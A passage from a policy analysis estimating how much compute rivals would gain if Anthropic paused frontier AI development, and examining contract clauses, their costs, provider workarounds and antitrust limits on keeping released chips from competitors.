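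OpenAI and Anthropic also want small blocks of chips. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects were running late. At Colossus 1's power use per GPU, a site that size holds only about 14,000 to 21,000 GPUs.

In every recorded transfer where the taker is known, the compute went to an AI developer or a company that supplied one. These transfers suggest that rivals would gain about 90% of the compute a pausing developer releases. That is probably too high for the whole market, because a developer that moves into one cluster may let its lease on another lapse. A reasonable range is 40% to 90%.

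Chinese developers would get few of these chips because the United States restricts their export and remote use. Chinese companies together had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. That is about as many as Anthropic alone had, though the estimate excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use abroad.

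### How strongly progress responds to compute

Doubling a developer's compute does not usually double its speed, because it also needs ideas, data and staff. If rivals' compute rises by a proportion g, the calculation here takes their speed-up to be

(1 + g)^a − 1

where a measures how strongly progress responds to compute. When a is 0.5, a developer with four times as much compute advances twice as fast. When a is 1 it advances four times as fast, and when a is 0 it gains nothing.

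Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses 0.5 in an economic model of a frontier developer, as an illustration rather than an estimate. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* starts from the same value for software progress, but uses a formula in which a changes as conditions change. Research there depends on compute, K, and on the labour of people and AI systems, N. With the essay's settings, the formula implies

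a = K^ρ / (K^ρ + N^ρ), with ρ = −0.2

Both inputs start at 1, so a starts at 0.5. If AI agents multiplied labour by ten while compute stayed the same, a would rise to 0.61, and if they multiplied it by a hundred, a would rise to 0.72. Extra chips would therefore help a rival that had automated much of its research more than one that still waited for its staff to review code.

The evidence on how well labour can replace compute is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from AI companies. Compute and labour replace each other easily in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, *a* is close to 1 for a developer that is short of chips and close to 0 for one that is short of researchers. Both models rely on limited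 data about research compute and wages.

The value of a may also be higher for overall progress than for software research alone, because extra chips allow larger training runs as well as more experiments. Nobody knows the true value, but a range of 0.3 to 0.8 seems wide enough to reflect that uncertainty and still be useful.

### From released chips to days gained

Suppose Anthropic releases 400,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is about a third of what it had at the end of 2025, and about a third is also the lower estimate of what a full development pause would leave idle. Let L be 0.9, which allows for suppliers cutting back slightly or for the chips standing idle for about five weeks between tenants. With a rival share of 0.4, rivals gain

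400,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 144,000 H100-equivalents

The four rivals already have 4.94 million, so their compute rises by 2.9%. If a is 0.5, they advance 1.4% faster and gain about five days in a year.

In a high case, Anthropic releases all its compute, L is 1, and OpenAI takes nine-tenths of that compute. OpenAI's compute then rises 61%, by 1.07 million from a base of 1.74 million. OpenAI advances 27% faster and gains more than three months. The table also includes a middle case in which a third of Anthropic's compute moves and OpenAI again takes nine-tenths.

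| Case | Rise in rivals' compute | Gain in a year if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a third released, spread over four rivals and other customers | 2.9% | 3 days | 5 days | 9 days |
| Middle: a third released, mostly to OpenAI | 21% | 21 days | 36 days | 59 days |
| High: everything released, mostly to OpenAI | 61% | 56 days | 99 days | 170 days |

The results depend far more on who receives the chips than on the value of *a*. The gain is about seven times as large in the middle case as in the low case, even though Anthropic releases no more chips in the middle case.

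The calculation assumes that rivals split the extra chips between research and inference in the same proportion as their existing chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so if it used all the new chips for research, its gain would roughly double.

The year-old figures may understate Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold. If computing power followed spending, Anthropic would have 91% as much compute as OpenAI by the end of 2026, up from 68% a year earlier, and the high case would give OpenAI about 127 days instead of 99. Forecasts of Anthropic's size differ, however. In an investor memo published as *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the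 end of 2026, against Parekh's 5, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number.

Growth in a rival's own computing power during the pause would instead reduce the gain. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so again while the block of released chips stayed the same size, the block would matter less over time, and the gain in the high case would fall from 99 days to about 56. If Anthropic also gave up capacity that it was due to receive during the year, the block would grow too and the gain would fall less.

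The speed-up may also fade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within two open families, Llama and Qwen. It plots their training compute against their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. If progress follows compute that closely, a one-time addition of chips would move a rival ahead once, and it would then continue at its old pace. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, it grows by 2.9% in about a week and by 61% in about four months, so extra chips in those amounts would put the developer roughly that far ahead of schedule. These figures are close to the ones in the table.

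The contracts make the high case unlikely within a year, because that case requires Google, Amazon and Microsoft to pass on all their Anthropic capacity on the first day. In the example of a complete stop from January to June 2027, only SpaceX's chips become available, and these average 9% to 17% of the total. If that fraction of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents went mostly to OpenAI, OpenAI would gain about a week over the six months. Under the low case's assumptions, each of the four rivals would gain about a day.

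SpaceX might also keep the chips for xAI. Epoch AI put Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and reported that SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million at Colossus 2. Adding Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 would raise xAI's compute by 21% and speed up its progress by 10%, which is equivalent to five extra weeks of progress in a year. The true rise would be larger, because SpaceX rents out part of Colossus 2. A small developer gains the most from a given number of chips, but if it is also well behind, the gain may not change who reaches a dangerous capability first.

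### What rivals could not use at once

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so the calculation treats every chip as equally useful to every developer. Anthropic's chips are less useful to other developers than most. At the end of 2025, its Amazon campus in Indiana had Trainium2 chips worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 42% of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* describes Anthropic as by far the largest user of Trainium and says its two largest Amazon data centres hold perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips.

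If OpenAI could use none of the Indiana chips in the first year, its gain in the high case would fall from 99 days to 60. The gain would fall less if Amazon ran OpenAI's models for customers on those chips, because OpenAI could then move some of its own chips from inference to research.

Network layout limits training in a similar way. A rival that receives 400,000 chips at six sites cannot join them into one cluster for a single large run. It could run separate experiments at each site or serve customers there, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1. This limit may have little effect on the rival's total research if it has enough inference to move to those sites. But the move takes weeks, and a short pause could end before it is finished.

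Delivery dates determine how long the advantage lasts. If a rival receives released chips in April and its own new cluster opens in June, the released chips matter most in the two months between. Installation has become quicker. CoreWeave needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into use in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Chips that are already running would be more valuable to a rival if new projects were late, like those Uko described.

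### Customers, revenue and imitation

If a pause also led Anthropic's customers to switch to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need chips to serve them. Inference took about 40% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and that share would have been 476,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. If a third of that work moved to rivals, they would need about 159,000 H100-equivalents to handle it, slightly more than the 144,000 they gain in the low case. Rivals might then have less compute for research than before the pause, at least for a while.

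Rivals could avoid this by raising prices or limiting use. The new customers would also bring money. A third of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, is about $23 billion a year, almost half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. By Patel's figures, Anthropic can earn enough profit from a megawatt that serves customers to rent two to four more. OpenAI may earn less per megawatt, but its profit on these customers could still pay for more chips than the pause released.

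While the stock of chips is fixed, rivals can use the money from Anthropic's former customers only to outbid other renters, which raises the rivals' share. Over a year or two, they can use it to pay for new chips. Losing customers to rivals would tend to slow the rivals' research at first and speed it up later, so a short pause is safer in this respect than a long one. The effect is much smaller if Anthropic keeps selling its products.

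A pause by a leading developer also leaves its rivals with less to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for developers with less compute to keep up: improving their own algorithms faster, reproducing the leaders' innovations, or using the leaders' models, for instance by training on text that those models write. AI Futures Project argues that regulation slowing all American companies would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

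The benefit is smaller when only one American company pauses, because Chinese developers could copy OpenAI or Google instead. It is smallest for the rival that matters most, a developer level with Anthropic, because that developer has little to learn by copying Anthropic. Copying also cannot put any developer in the lead.

### Set against the progress that the pause prevents

One way to measure the loss is to count the compute used for frontier research. In the low case, Anthropic stops using 400,000 H100-equivalents for research and rivals gain 144,000. If rivals use half of their gain for research, they replace 18% of the research compute Anthropic stopped using. In the high case, which assumes Anthropic's 2025 research share of 60%, Anthropic stops using about 714,000 H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI adds about 536,000, replacing 75%. Total compute for frontier research falls in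 both cases, but in the high case much of what remains is concentrated in one company.

But the danger may depend more on when the first developer reaches some capability than on the total amount of research. If Anthropic would reach it in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15, a one-year pause by Anthropic would mean the rival reaches it first.

| Case | When the rival arrives | Effect of the pause on the first arrival |
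|---|---|---|
| Rival gains no compute | Month 15 | 3 months later |
| Low: 1.4% faster | Month 14.8 | 2.8 months later |
| Middle: 9.8% faster | Month 13.7 | 1.7 months later |
| High: 27% faster | Month 11.8 | About a week earlier |

The pause makes the first arrival earlier if the rival's speed-up is greater than Anthropic's lead divided by the time Anthropic would have needed. With a lead of 3 months and 12 months needed, the threshold is 25%, and only the high case exceeds it. With a lead of one month, the threshold is about 8%, and the middle case exceeds it too.

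For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so the limit cuts that compute by about three-quarters, and if *a* is 0.5, the company's progress would run at about half speed. A pause by one company does not limit its rivals in this way, and it can delay the first intelligence explosion by at most the length of that company's lead.

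The pausing developer may not lose the whole year either. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places a developer that resumes somewhere between continuing at its old rate and catching up to where it would have been. In Gan's model, catching up is easier because compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original path. This requires its compute to keep growing during the pause, so a developer that gives up its chips helps its rivals and also loses some of its ability to catch up.

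The length of Anthropic's lead therefore matters at least as much as the number of chips it releases. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The gaps between American developers are presumably shorter, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has lost ground to OpenAI. If the two are level, a pause by Anthropic alone does not delay the first arrival, and even the five days in the low case would bring it slightly closer.

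## Contract terms that would keep capacity from rivals

A developer and its cloud provider can agree before any pause what will happen to the chips. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives OpenAI exclusive use of the machines it reserves for as long as it pays. But OpenAI has no say over chips it has handed back, and Anthropic has none over chips that SpaceX reclaims on 90 days' notice. Five kinds of contract term could give developers a say over those chips.

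### Five terms

The most direct term is an exclusivity clause that bars the provider from re-letting the capacity to named competitors. If Anthropic gave up a cluster at Amazon under such a clause, Amazon could rent it to a bank or a drug company but not to OpenAI or Meta. This would cost Amazon the difference between what a rival would have paid and what the new customer pays.

Under a right of first refusal, Amazon would have to offer the returned chips to Anthropic on the same terms before renting them to OpenAI, and Anthropic could keep them by matching OpenAI's price. The right would not bar any customer outright. Anthropic would pay only for chips that a rival had offered to rent, and it would have a way to get its capacity back when it resumed. But new customers may not bother to negotiate for chips that Anthropic could take at the last moment.

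A contract could let a pausing developer keep its chips and pay a reduced rent while they are switched off. The provider would save only the electricity, about 2% of the rent in the example of 50,000 chips, so any larger discount would come out of its profit.

A limit on use lets a rival have the chips, but only for certain purposes, such as inference. OpenAI could comply with such a limit and still gain training capacity by moving its own inference onto Anthropic's old chips and training on the chips that this frees up.

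The last term would require the provider to offer the chips for safety research or ordinary business use, perhaps for 30 days, before renting them to anyone else. This would delay a rival by a month at most, and by less if the provider can start looking for customers during the notice period.

### Microsoft's former rights over OpenAI

Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI restricted where OpenAI could buy computing but left Microsoft free to supply anyone. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it was replacing its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). It had also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity, mainly for research and training.

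The right of first refusal lasted nine months. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that it had given up the right and that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI still had to sell software developers access to its models through Microsoft's cloud, until Microsoft (2026) agreed in April that OpenAI could serve all its products through any provider. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon might breach their contract.

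So companies of this size can agree to a right of first refusal over computing, but it may not last once the company it restricts has good reasons to deal with others. A provider that promised Anthropic not to supply OpenAI would have such a reason, because OpenAI is one of the few customers large enough to fill a released cluster.

The October agreement also capped the computing Microsoft could use for its models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. The caps applied until OpenAI declared that AGI existed. An auditor could check caps like these more easily than a ban on "frontier training", but the companies set them well above the largest training systems of the time, so they restricted nothing at first.

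The companies had agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, which let outsiders settle a technical question worth billions of dollars. They dropped the AGI clause six months later, apparently before the panel had anything to verify, so nobody learned whether the arrangement would work.

### Musk's condition for SpaceX's chips

When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX kept the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

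The newsletter Sensemaker objected that nobody had defined harm or said who would judge it. It quoted Simon Willison, who said Musk would presumably decide himself and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic was not deterred and went on to rent far more from SpaceX. After the initial periods, though, SpaceX can end the agreements for any reason on 90 days' notice, so a right to reclaim the chips for harm would then only let it take them back sooner.

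Musk's condition would also work against a pause in one respect, because it lets SpaceX take chips from a developer it considers dangerous and give them to anyone, including xAI. A clause for safety pauses would have to restrict SpaceX as well. Musk promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX wanted the chips back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, but he also made that promise in a post.

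### Nvidia's approved customers

The closest thing to a ban on re-letting comes from the chip maker Nvidia. In July 2026 it began offering credit support to smaller cloud companies, under which it would rent back capacity they could not sell and take a share of their revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had told some of them to lease the chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia also preferred that they lease to several smaller AI companies rather than one large customer.

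Some providers refused, arguing that they should choose their own customers, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals and that its staff worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia replied that the programme was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treated this as a denial of the pause, but Nvidia did not mention the approved customers in that statement or in its July description of the programme.

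Nvidia got further with restrictions on Chinese customers. Early in November it told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The instruction was verbal and applied only to new contracts, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. After the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, companies that sell Nvidia's chips refused to supply cloud providers that would rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese firms (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC).

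Cloud companies will therefore accept limits on whom they supply, at least when they would otherwise have no chips to rent. A developer has much less leverage than Nvidia, since a provider that dislikes the developer's terms can look for another customer. The strictest limits also followed a government rule, and no rule requires Amazon to keep chips from OpenAI.

### A sample clause

A safety-pause clause could combine a ban on re-letting with the option of leaving the chips off:

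| Part | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer stops all frontier training, at every provider, because of a documented safety concern |
| Certifier | Three experts, whom both companies choose when they sign, confirm within 14 days that the developer has stopped and has given a genuine reason |
| Duration | 90 days, which the developer can extend once; it ends early if frontier training resumes anywhere |
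| Fee | The developer pays the provider whatever rent the restrictions cost it |
| Banned recipients | Any company that has trained a model above an agreed amount of computing in the past two years, including the provider's own AI division, and anyone renting on its behalf |
| Audit | An outside auditor checks power use, job records and customer lists, and tells the developer only whether the provider has complied |

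The ban would start when the developer stopped, because otherwise a provider could sign a new tenant during the 14 days of checking. If the experts rejected the claim, the ban would end and the developer would still owe the fee for those days.

The experts would have to decide only whether training had stopped and why, not whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic has said that tests often cannot determine whether a model is dangerous, and a panel that needed proof would rule against most early warnings. It is easier to establish whether training has stopped. The experts could judge the developer's reason for stopping from its internal records, which should show whether staff raised the concern before anyone mentioned the clause.

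The clause defines the banned companies by how much computing they use, because a list of names would go out of date. Reflection AI, for example, was still training its models when it rented a cluster from SpaceX, and might not have appeared on a list drawn up that month. The clause would also have to specify who measures the computing, since developers rarely publish the amount.

Cloud companies do hand over their customer lists, even though the lists are sensitive. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires the lists, and each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates chips. Providers would be more reluctant to show the lists to a customer that competes with the others on them, so the auditor would need to keep them confidential.

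### What the clause would cost

The fair price is roughly the rent the provider gives up. For 50,000 chips at $5 an hour each, six months' rent is $1.1 billion. The table uses invented rents and delays to compare the five terms for a provider that could otherwise re-let the chips immediately at that rent.

| Term | Assumption | Rent the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on named competitors | Other tenants pay $4 and start a month later | $0.37 billion |
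| Right of first refusal | The developer matches a rival's offer or lets the chips go at once | Almost none |
| Idle chips | No tenant for six months | $1.1 billion |
| Limit on use | The tenant pays $4.50 because it cannot train on the chips | $0.11 billion |
| Safety research and business first | Nobody suitable appears for 30 days | $0.18 billion |

Newer chips cost more to keep from rivals. At the $7.19 an hour that Faisal gives for Nvidia's B300, leaving 50,000 of them switched off for six months would cost about $1.6 billion.

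A developer could pay for the clause in advance, like insurance. If both companies thought there was a 5% chance of a six-month pause in any year, the ban would cost the provider an average of $18 million a year, less than 1% of the annual rent of $2.2 billion. The right to leave the chips off and pay nothing would cost about $55 million a year, or 2.5%. Providers would probably charge more, because the developer decides when to pause and knows better how likely a pause is.

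These prices assume that a provider can rent the chips to customers other than frontier developers. SpaceX would struggle to do that at the scale on which Anthropic rents from it. If only another frontier developer could replace Anthropic, a ban would cost nearly as much as leaving all the chips off, which comes to $18.6 billion over six months at the full rate.

Anthropic may already have exclusive use of its machines at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If so, it would need a new clause only to get a discount. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $34 billion a year, so even a 10% discount would cost the three companies $1.7 billion over six months. If the companies are instead free to run the idle machines themselves, a ban on rivals using them would cost the companies whatever a rival would have paid on top of Anthropic's payments.

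### How a provider could get round it

Google trains Gemini on the same type of chip that it rents to Anthropic, so a ban on rivals using the released chips would achieve very little unless it covered Google's own AI work. Under a ban that did, Google would have to leave chips off, or rent them to others, while its own researchers were short of them, and let an auditor see what those researchers were running. Google would also learn early that Anthropic was pausing, and perhaps why, which is useful information for a competitor.

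In the SpaceX contract, the clause would have to stay in force after the contract ended. Otherwise SpaceX could give notice during a pause, and the ban would end with the contract 90 days later. Musk kept the lease short in case compute became scarce, and a long pause by Anthropic might well come at such a time. A developer that wanted reliable protection would do better to buy it from a provider with no frontier models of its own, such as Oracle or CoreWeave, and to move the work it continued during the pause onto chips from Google or SpaceX.

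But a provider with no AI ambitions can defeat a ban on renting the released chips to rivals by moving its customers around. Suppose it has 200,000 similar chips, of which Anthropic rents 50,000, OpenAI 50,000 and various banks 100,000. When Anthropic pauses and gives up its chips, the provider moves half of the banks' work onto them and rents OpenAI the 50,000 chips this frees. OpenAI now has 100,000 chips, twice as many as before, none of which Anthropic had rented.

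The clause could prevent this by limiting the total capacity that a provider supplies to banned companies, whichever machines they use. In the example, OpenAI would stay at 50,000 chips plus any deliveries it had agreed before the pause. Similarly, the US rule on Chinese customers requires an overseas data centre to have a licence once the processing power it supplies to Chinese firms passes a set total.

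A limit on the total is hard to apply to a provider that is growing. Microsoft, for example, could use released chips to speed up deliveries it already owes OpenAI. The clause would therefore have to fix delivery dates as well as quantities, and OpenAI would have good reason to complain if Microsoft then held back chips it had ready.

Leaving the chips off avoids the problem, because the provider cannot move customers onto machines that are not running. In the table, this costs three times as much as the ban, but it keeps the capacity from rivals far more reliably. It also prevents the move from freeing capacity for rivals at other providers. If a bank left Oracle for Anthropic's old chips at Amazon, Oracle could rent the chips the bank had used to OpenAI, and no contract between Anthropic and Amazon could prevent that.

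### Lenders and misuse

A company that lends money against chips can usually take them if the borrower defaults, and it will want to sell or lease them to whoever pays most. A contract's ban on supplying rivals may not bind a lender that has not signed it. The developer could ask the lender to sign a separate promise to respect the ban, much as lenders to landlords often promise not to evict a tenant who keeps paying. The lender would probably agree only if the fee covered the loan payments in full, and it would put a lower value on the chips if the most likely buyers could not have them.

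Broadcom's position is more complicated, because it leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and also lends it the rent. The loan can pay only for that lease and never comes as cash, so Anthropic could not use it to pay another provider for idle chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. If a reduced fee counted as a breach, Anthropic would pay about $40 million more a year in interest on each billion dollars of rent it borrowed. Anthropic would need Broadcom's agreement before relying on a reduced-fee term.

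A developer might also use the clause to hurt its competitors. It could finish a training run, announce a safety concern and lock up 50,000 chips while a rival was trying to catch up. The $1.1 billion fee alone would not deter it. That is about 3% of the roughly $34 billion in revenue that Anthropic takes in every six months, and keeping a rival short of compute at the right moment could be worth more.

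The trigger is a better safeguard, because the developer has to stop all its own frontier training for as long as the ban lasts. A company in a close race would lose a lot by stopping. It would lose less just after finishing a large run, so the experts should examine pauses that begin then most closely. The clause could also be limited to capacity that the developer had been using for training over the previous three months, to stop it from reserving extra chips to deny them to others.

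### Competition law

Lawyers call an agreement between a supplier and its customer vertical, and one between competitors horizontal. Vertical restrictions often have ordinary business reasons, and courts tolerate them much more readily than horizontal ones.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge a vertical restriction by its actual effects, under a test called the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court applied in Ohio v. American Express (2018). The challenger must first show that the restriction substantially harms competition in a particular market, which for a vertical restriction normally requires proof of market power. The defendant can then offer a justification, but the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive term would have served the same purpose.

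A contract term that kept 50,000 chips from rivals would probably survive an antitrust challenge. 50,000 H100s would be about 0.3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and courts rarely object to exclusive contracts that close off less than about 30% of a market. A challenger would argue for a narrower market, such as large connected clusters available within months, where 50,000 chips would be a much bigger share.

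The safety motive may help a developer less than it expects, because US courts look for benefits to competition. The developer could instead argue that developers will sign longer contracts, and providers will build more data centres, if the capacity released by a pause does not go to a rival.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition. A regulation exempts most agreements between a supplier and a customer if neither has more than 30% of the relevant market and the agreement avoids certain serious restrictions, such as fixing resale prices. The exemption covers sales of goods and services but not pure leases, so it might not cover a contract for a whole data centre. A contract outside the exemption can still be legal if its benefits reach consumers, the restriction is necessary to achieve them, and enough competition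 remains.

A clause between Anthropic and Google would be harder to defend under either system. Both companies sell AI models, so a promise by Google to leave chips idle instead of training Gemini on them would look like an agreement between competitors to produce less.

The risk also rises with the developer's share of the compute that providers sell. If a small customer's contract keeps some chips from its rivals, they can rent others, but they may have no other source if a customer that buys half of all chips gets the same terms from every provider. Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the EU treaty apply to the conduct of a single dominant company, and a company can be dominant as a buyer. In 2007 the EU's highest court upheld a fine on British Airways for abusing its position as a buyer of travel agents' services.

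The American case United States v. Alcoa (1945) is closer to this situation. The appeals court described how the aluminium maker had got power companies to promise not to supply electricity to anyone else for making aluminium. It found that Alcoa was an illegal monopolist, although mainly for other reasons. A developer that paid cloud providers not to supply its rivals would be making a very similar bargain, and would need to show that the restriction was short and that it had stopped training too.

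Anthropic had about 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 11%, so neither was close to dominant. But their shares are growing quickly, and both companies already matter a great deal to particular providers. According to Sean, Amazon's minimum revenue from Anthropic equals about 19% of the contracted revenue its cloud business has yet to earn.

Nvidia's staff worried about antitrust because the company supplies so much of the market, though no regulator had opened an inquiry into its revenue-sharing programme by late August, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). Barring rivals from a few per cent of the market's chips would be fairly safe legally, but they could easily rent elsewhere. A ban that covered enough chips to slow them down would be much harder to defend.

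## Providers withholding capacity together

If Amazon refused to rent OpenAI the chips Anthropic had released, OpenAI could try Oracle, Microsoft or SpaceX. Amazon would lose a large customer, and the refusal would probably delay OpenAI only by the few weeks it took to arrange another lease. To slow OpenAI down, most of the other providers with spare chips would have to refuse too. That would take coordinated withholding, an agreement among providers not to supply released capacity to competing frontier developers.

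### Two providers and one customer

Suppose a pausing developer has given up 50,000 chips at each of two providers, and a rival wants 50,000 in total for six months. The rival would pay $5 an hour per chip. Other tenants would pay $4 and start a month later. If both providers offer their chips, the rival rents 25,000 from each.

Suppose also that each provider would give up $0.3 billion to keep the rival from getting any of these chips, perhaps because it fears what the rival might build or because it owns shares in the pausing developer. The table adds this $0.3 billion to the rent when both withhold.

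| | B withholds | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A: $1.03 billion; B: $1.03 billion | A: $0.73 billion; B: $1.10 billion |
| A supplies | A: $1.10 billion; B: $0.73 billion | A: $0.91 billion; B: $0.91 billion |

Supplying the rival pays A more whatever B does. If B withholds, A gets $1.10 billion by supplying and $1.03 billion by withholding. If B supplies, A gets $0.91 billion by supplying and $0.73 billion by withholding, and the rival still gets all 50,000 chips by renting them from B. B faces the same choice, so both supply, and each ends up with $0.12 billion less than if both had withheld. The providers face the same prisoner's dilemma that Axios described among developers.

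The result depends on the $0.3 billion, an invented figure for how much each provider values keeping the chips from the rival. If the figure were below about $0.18 billion, both providers would do better by supplying the chips and would have no reason to agree to withhold them. If it were above about $0.37 billion, each would withhold them as long as it was sure the other would too.

Microsoft probably falls below the lower figure when the rival is OpenAI, because it owns a large part of OpenAI. Google and SpaceX might be above the higher figure, but their reason would be commercial, since OpenAI competes with their models. They would also want to use the chips themselves.

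### Making the agreement hold

Providers that expected more pauses might withhold capacity now so that the others would do the same next time. In the example, a provider that breaks the agreement gains $0.07 billion at once. If the other provider then stops cooperating for good, the first loses $0.12 billion at every later pause. This threat works only if the next pause counts for at least 36% as much as the present one. Long safety pauses are rare, so the threat is slightly too weak: with a 5% chance of one each year, and future money discounted at 10% a year, the next pause counts for about 33%.

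Monitoring would help more. If each provider could tell within a month that the other was supplying the rival, and responded by supplying it too, the provider that cheated first would gain about $11 million in the first month and lose about $98 million over the other five.

An outside auditor could check power use and customer lists, as in the sample clause. The providers should not check each other's lists. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that sharing customer data can help companies collude even without a formal agreement.

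A penalty of $0.2 billion for supplying the rival would make withholding the better choice whatever the other provider did. A payment of $0.2 billion to each provider that withheld would have the same effect. But a court would not enforce a penalty in an illegal agreement, and the payments could become expensive because the pausing developer would have to pay every provider with suitable spare chips, including ones it had never rented from. Any of them could demand more by threatening to supply the rival.

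### Chips outside the agreement

An agreement among the five largest providers would leave out specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, as well as many providers abroad. Each of these would benefit from staying out, because the pausing developer's rivals would have fewer places to rent compute and would pay more for it. The rivals could also order new chips, although these would take longer to arrive.

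The other, larger gap is that a ban on renting would not cover chips that developers or their parent companies own. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all rely heavily on such chips, and at the end of 2025 they had 3.2 million of the 4.9 million H100-equivalents held by Anthropic's four American rivals. Google and SpaceX could still take back the chips Anthropic uses and train Gemini and Grok on them. The ban would mainly restrict OpenAI, which rents most of its compute. To stop rivals gaining at OpenAI's expense, the agreement would have to limit what Google and SpaceX did with their own machines, and neither has an obvious reason to accept that.

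### Refusing alone and refusing together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to a "contract, combination … or conspiracy", so one company acting alone cannot break it. In United States v. Colgate (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a business may generally choose its own customers. Oracle could therefore announce that it would not rent a pausing developer's chips to any frontier developer. Section 2 would limit that choice only if Oracle had a monopoly or was close to getting one.

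If Amazon then independently decided to do the same, there would still be no agreement. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), consumers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the consumers had not given enough facts to suggest that the companies had agreed to this.

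But courts infer agreements from circumstantial evidence. One sign of an agreement is that each company did something that would have hurt it unless the others did the same. A provider that turned away its best-paying customer would fit that description.

A court may find that companies agreed to act together without direct evidence that they spoke to one another. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they restrict cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had agreed with one another. If Anthropic wrote to all the large cloud providers asking them not to supply OpenAI during a pause, and they all complied, OpenAI could similarly argue that the providers had agreed with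 one another.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued these companies in September over an alleged deal to slow AI development. The subscribers rely largely on public statements from 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three companies agreed with it. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, but the lawsuit may still make Google and SpaceX, which are also cloud providers, wary of endorsing any common policy on released chips.

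### Boycotts and the safety defence

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se" instead of applying the rule of reason, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendants cannot justify it. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. If providers agreed to leave released chips switched off, they would be restricting output.

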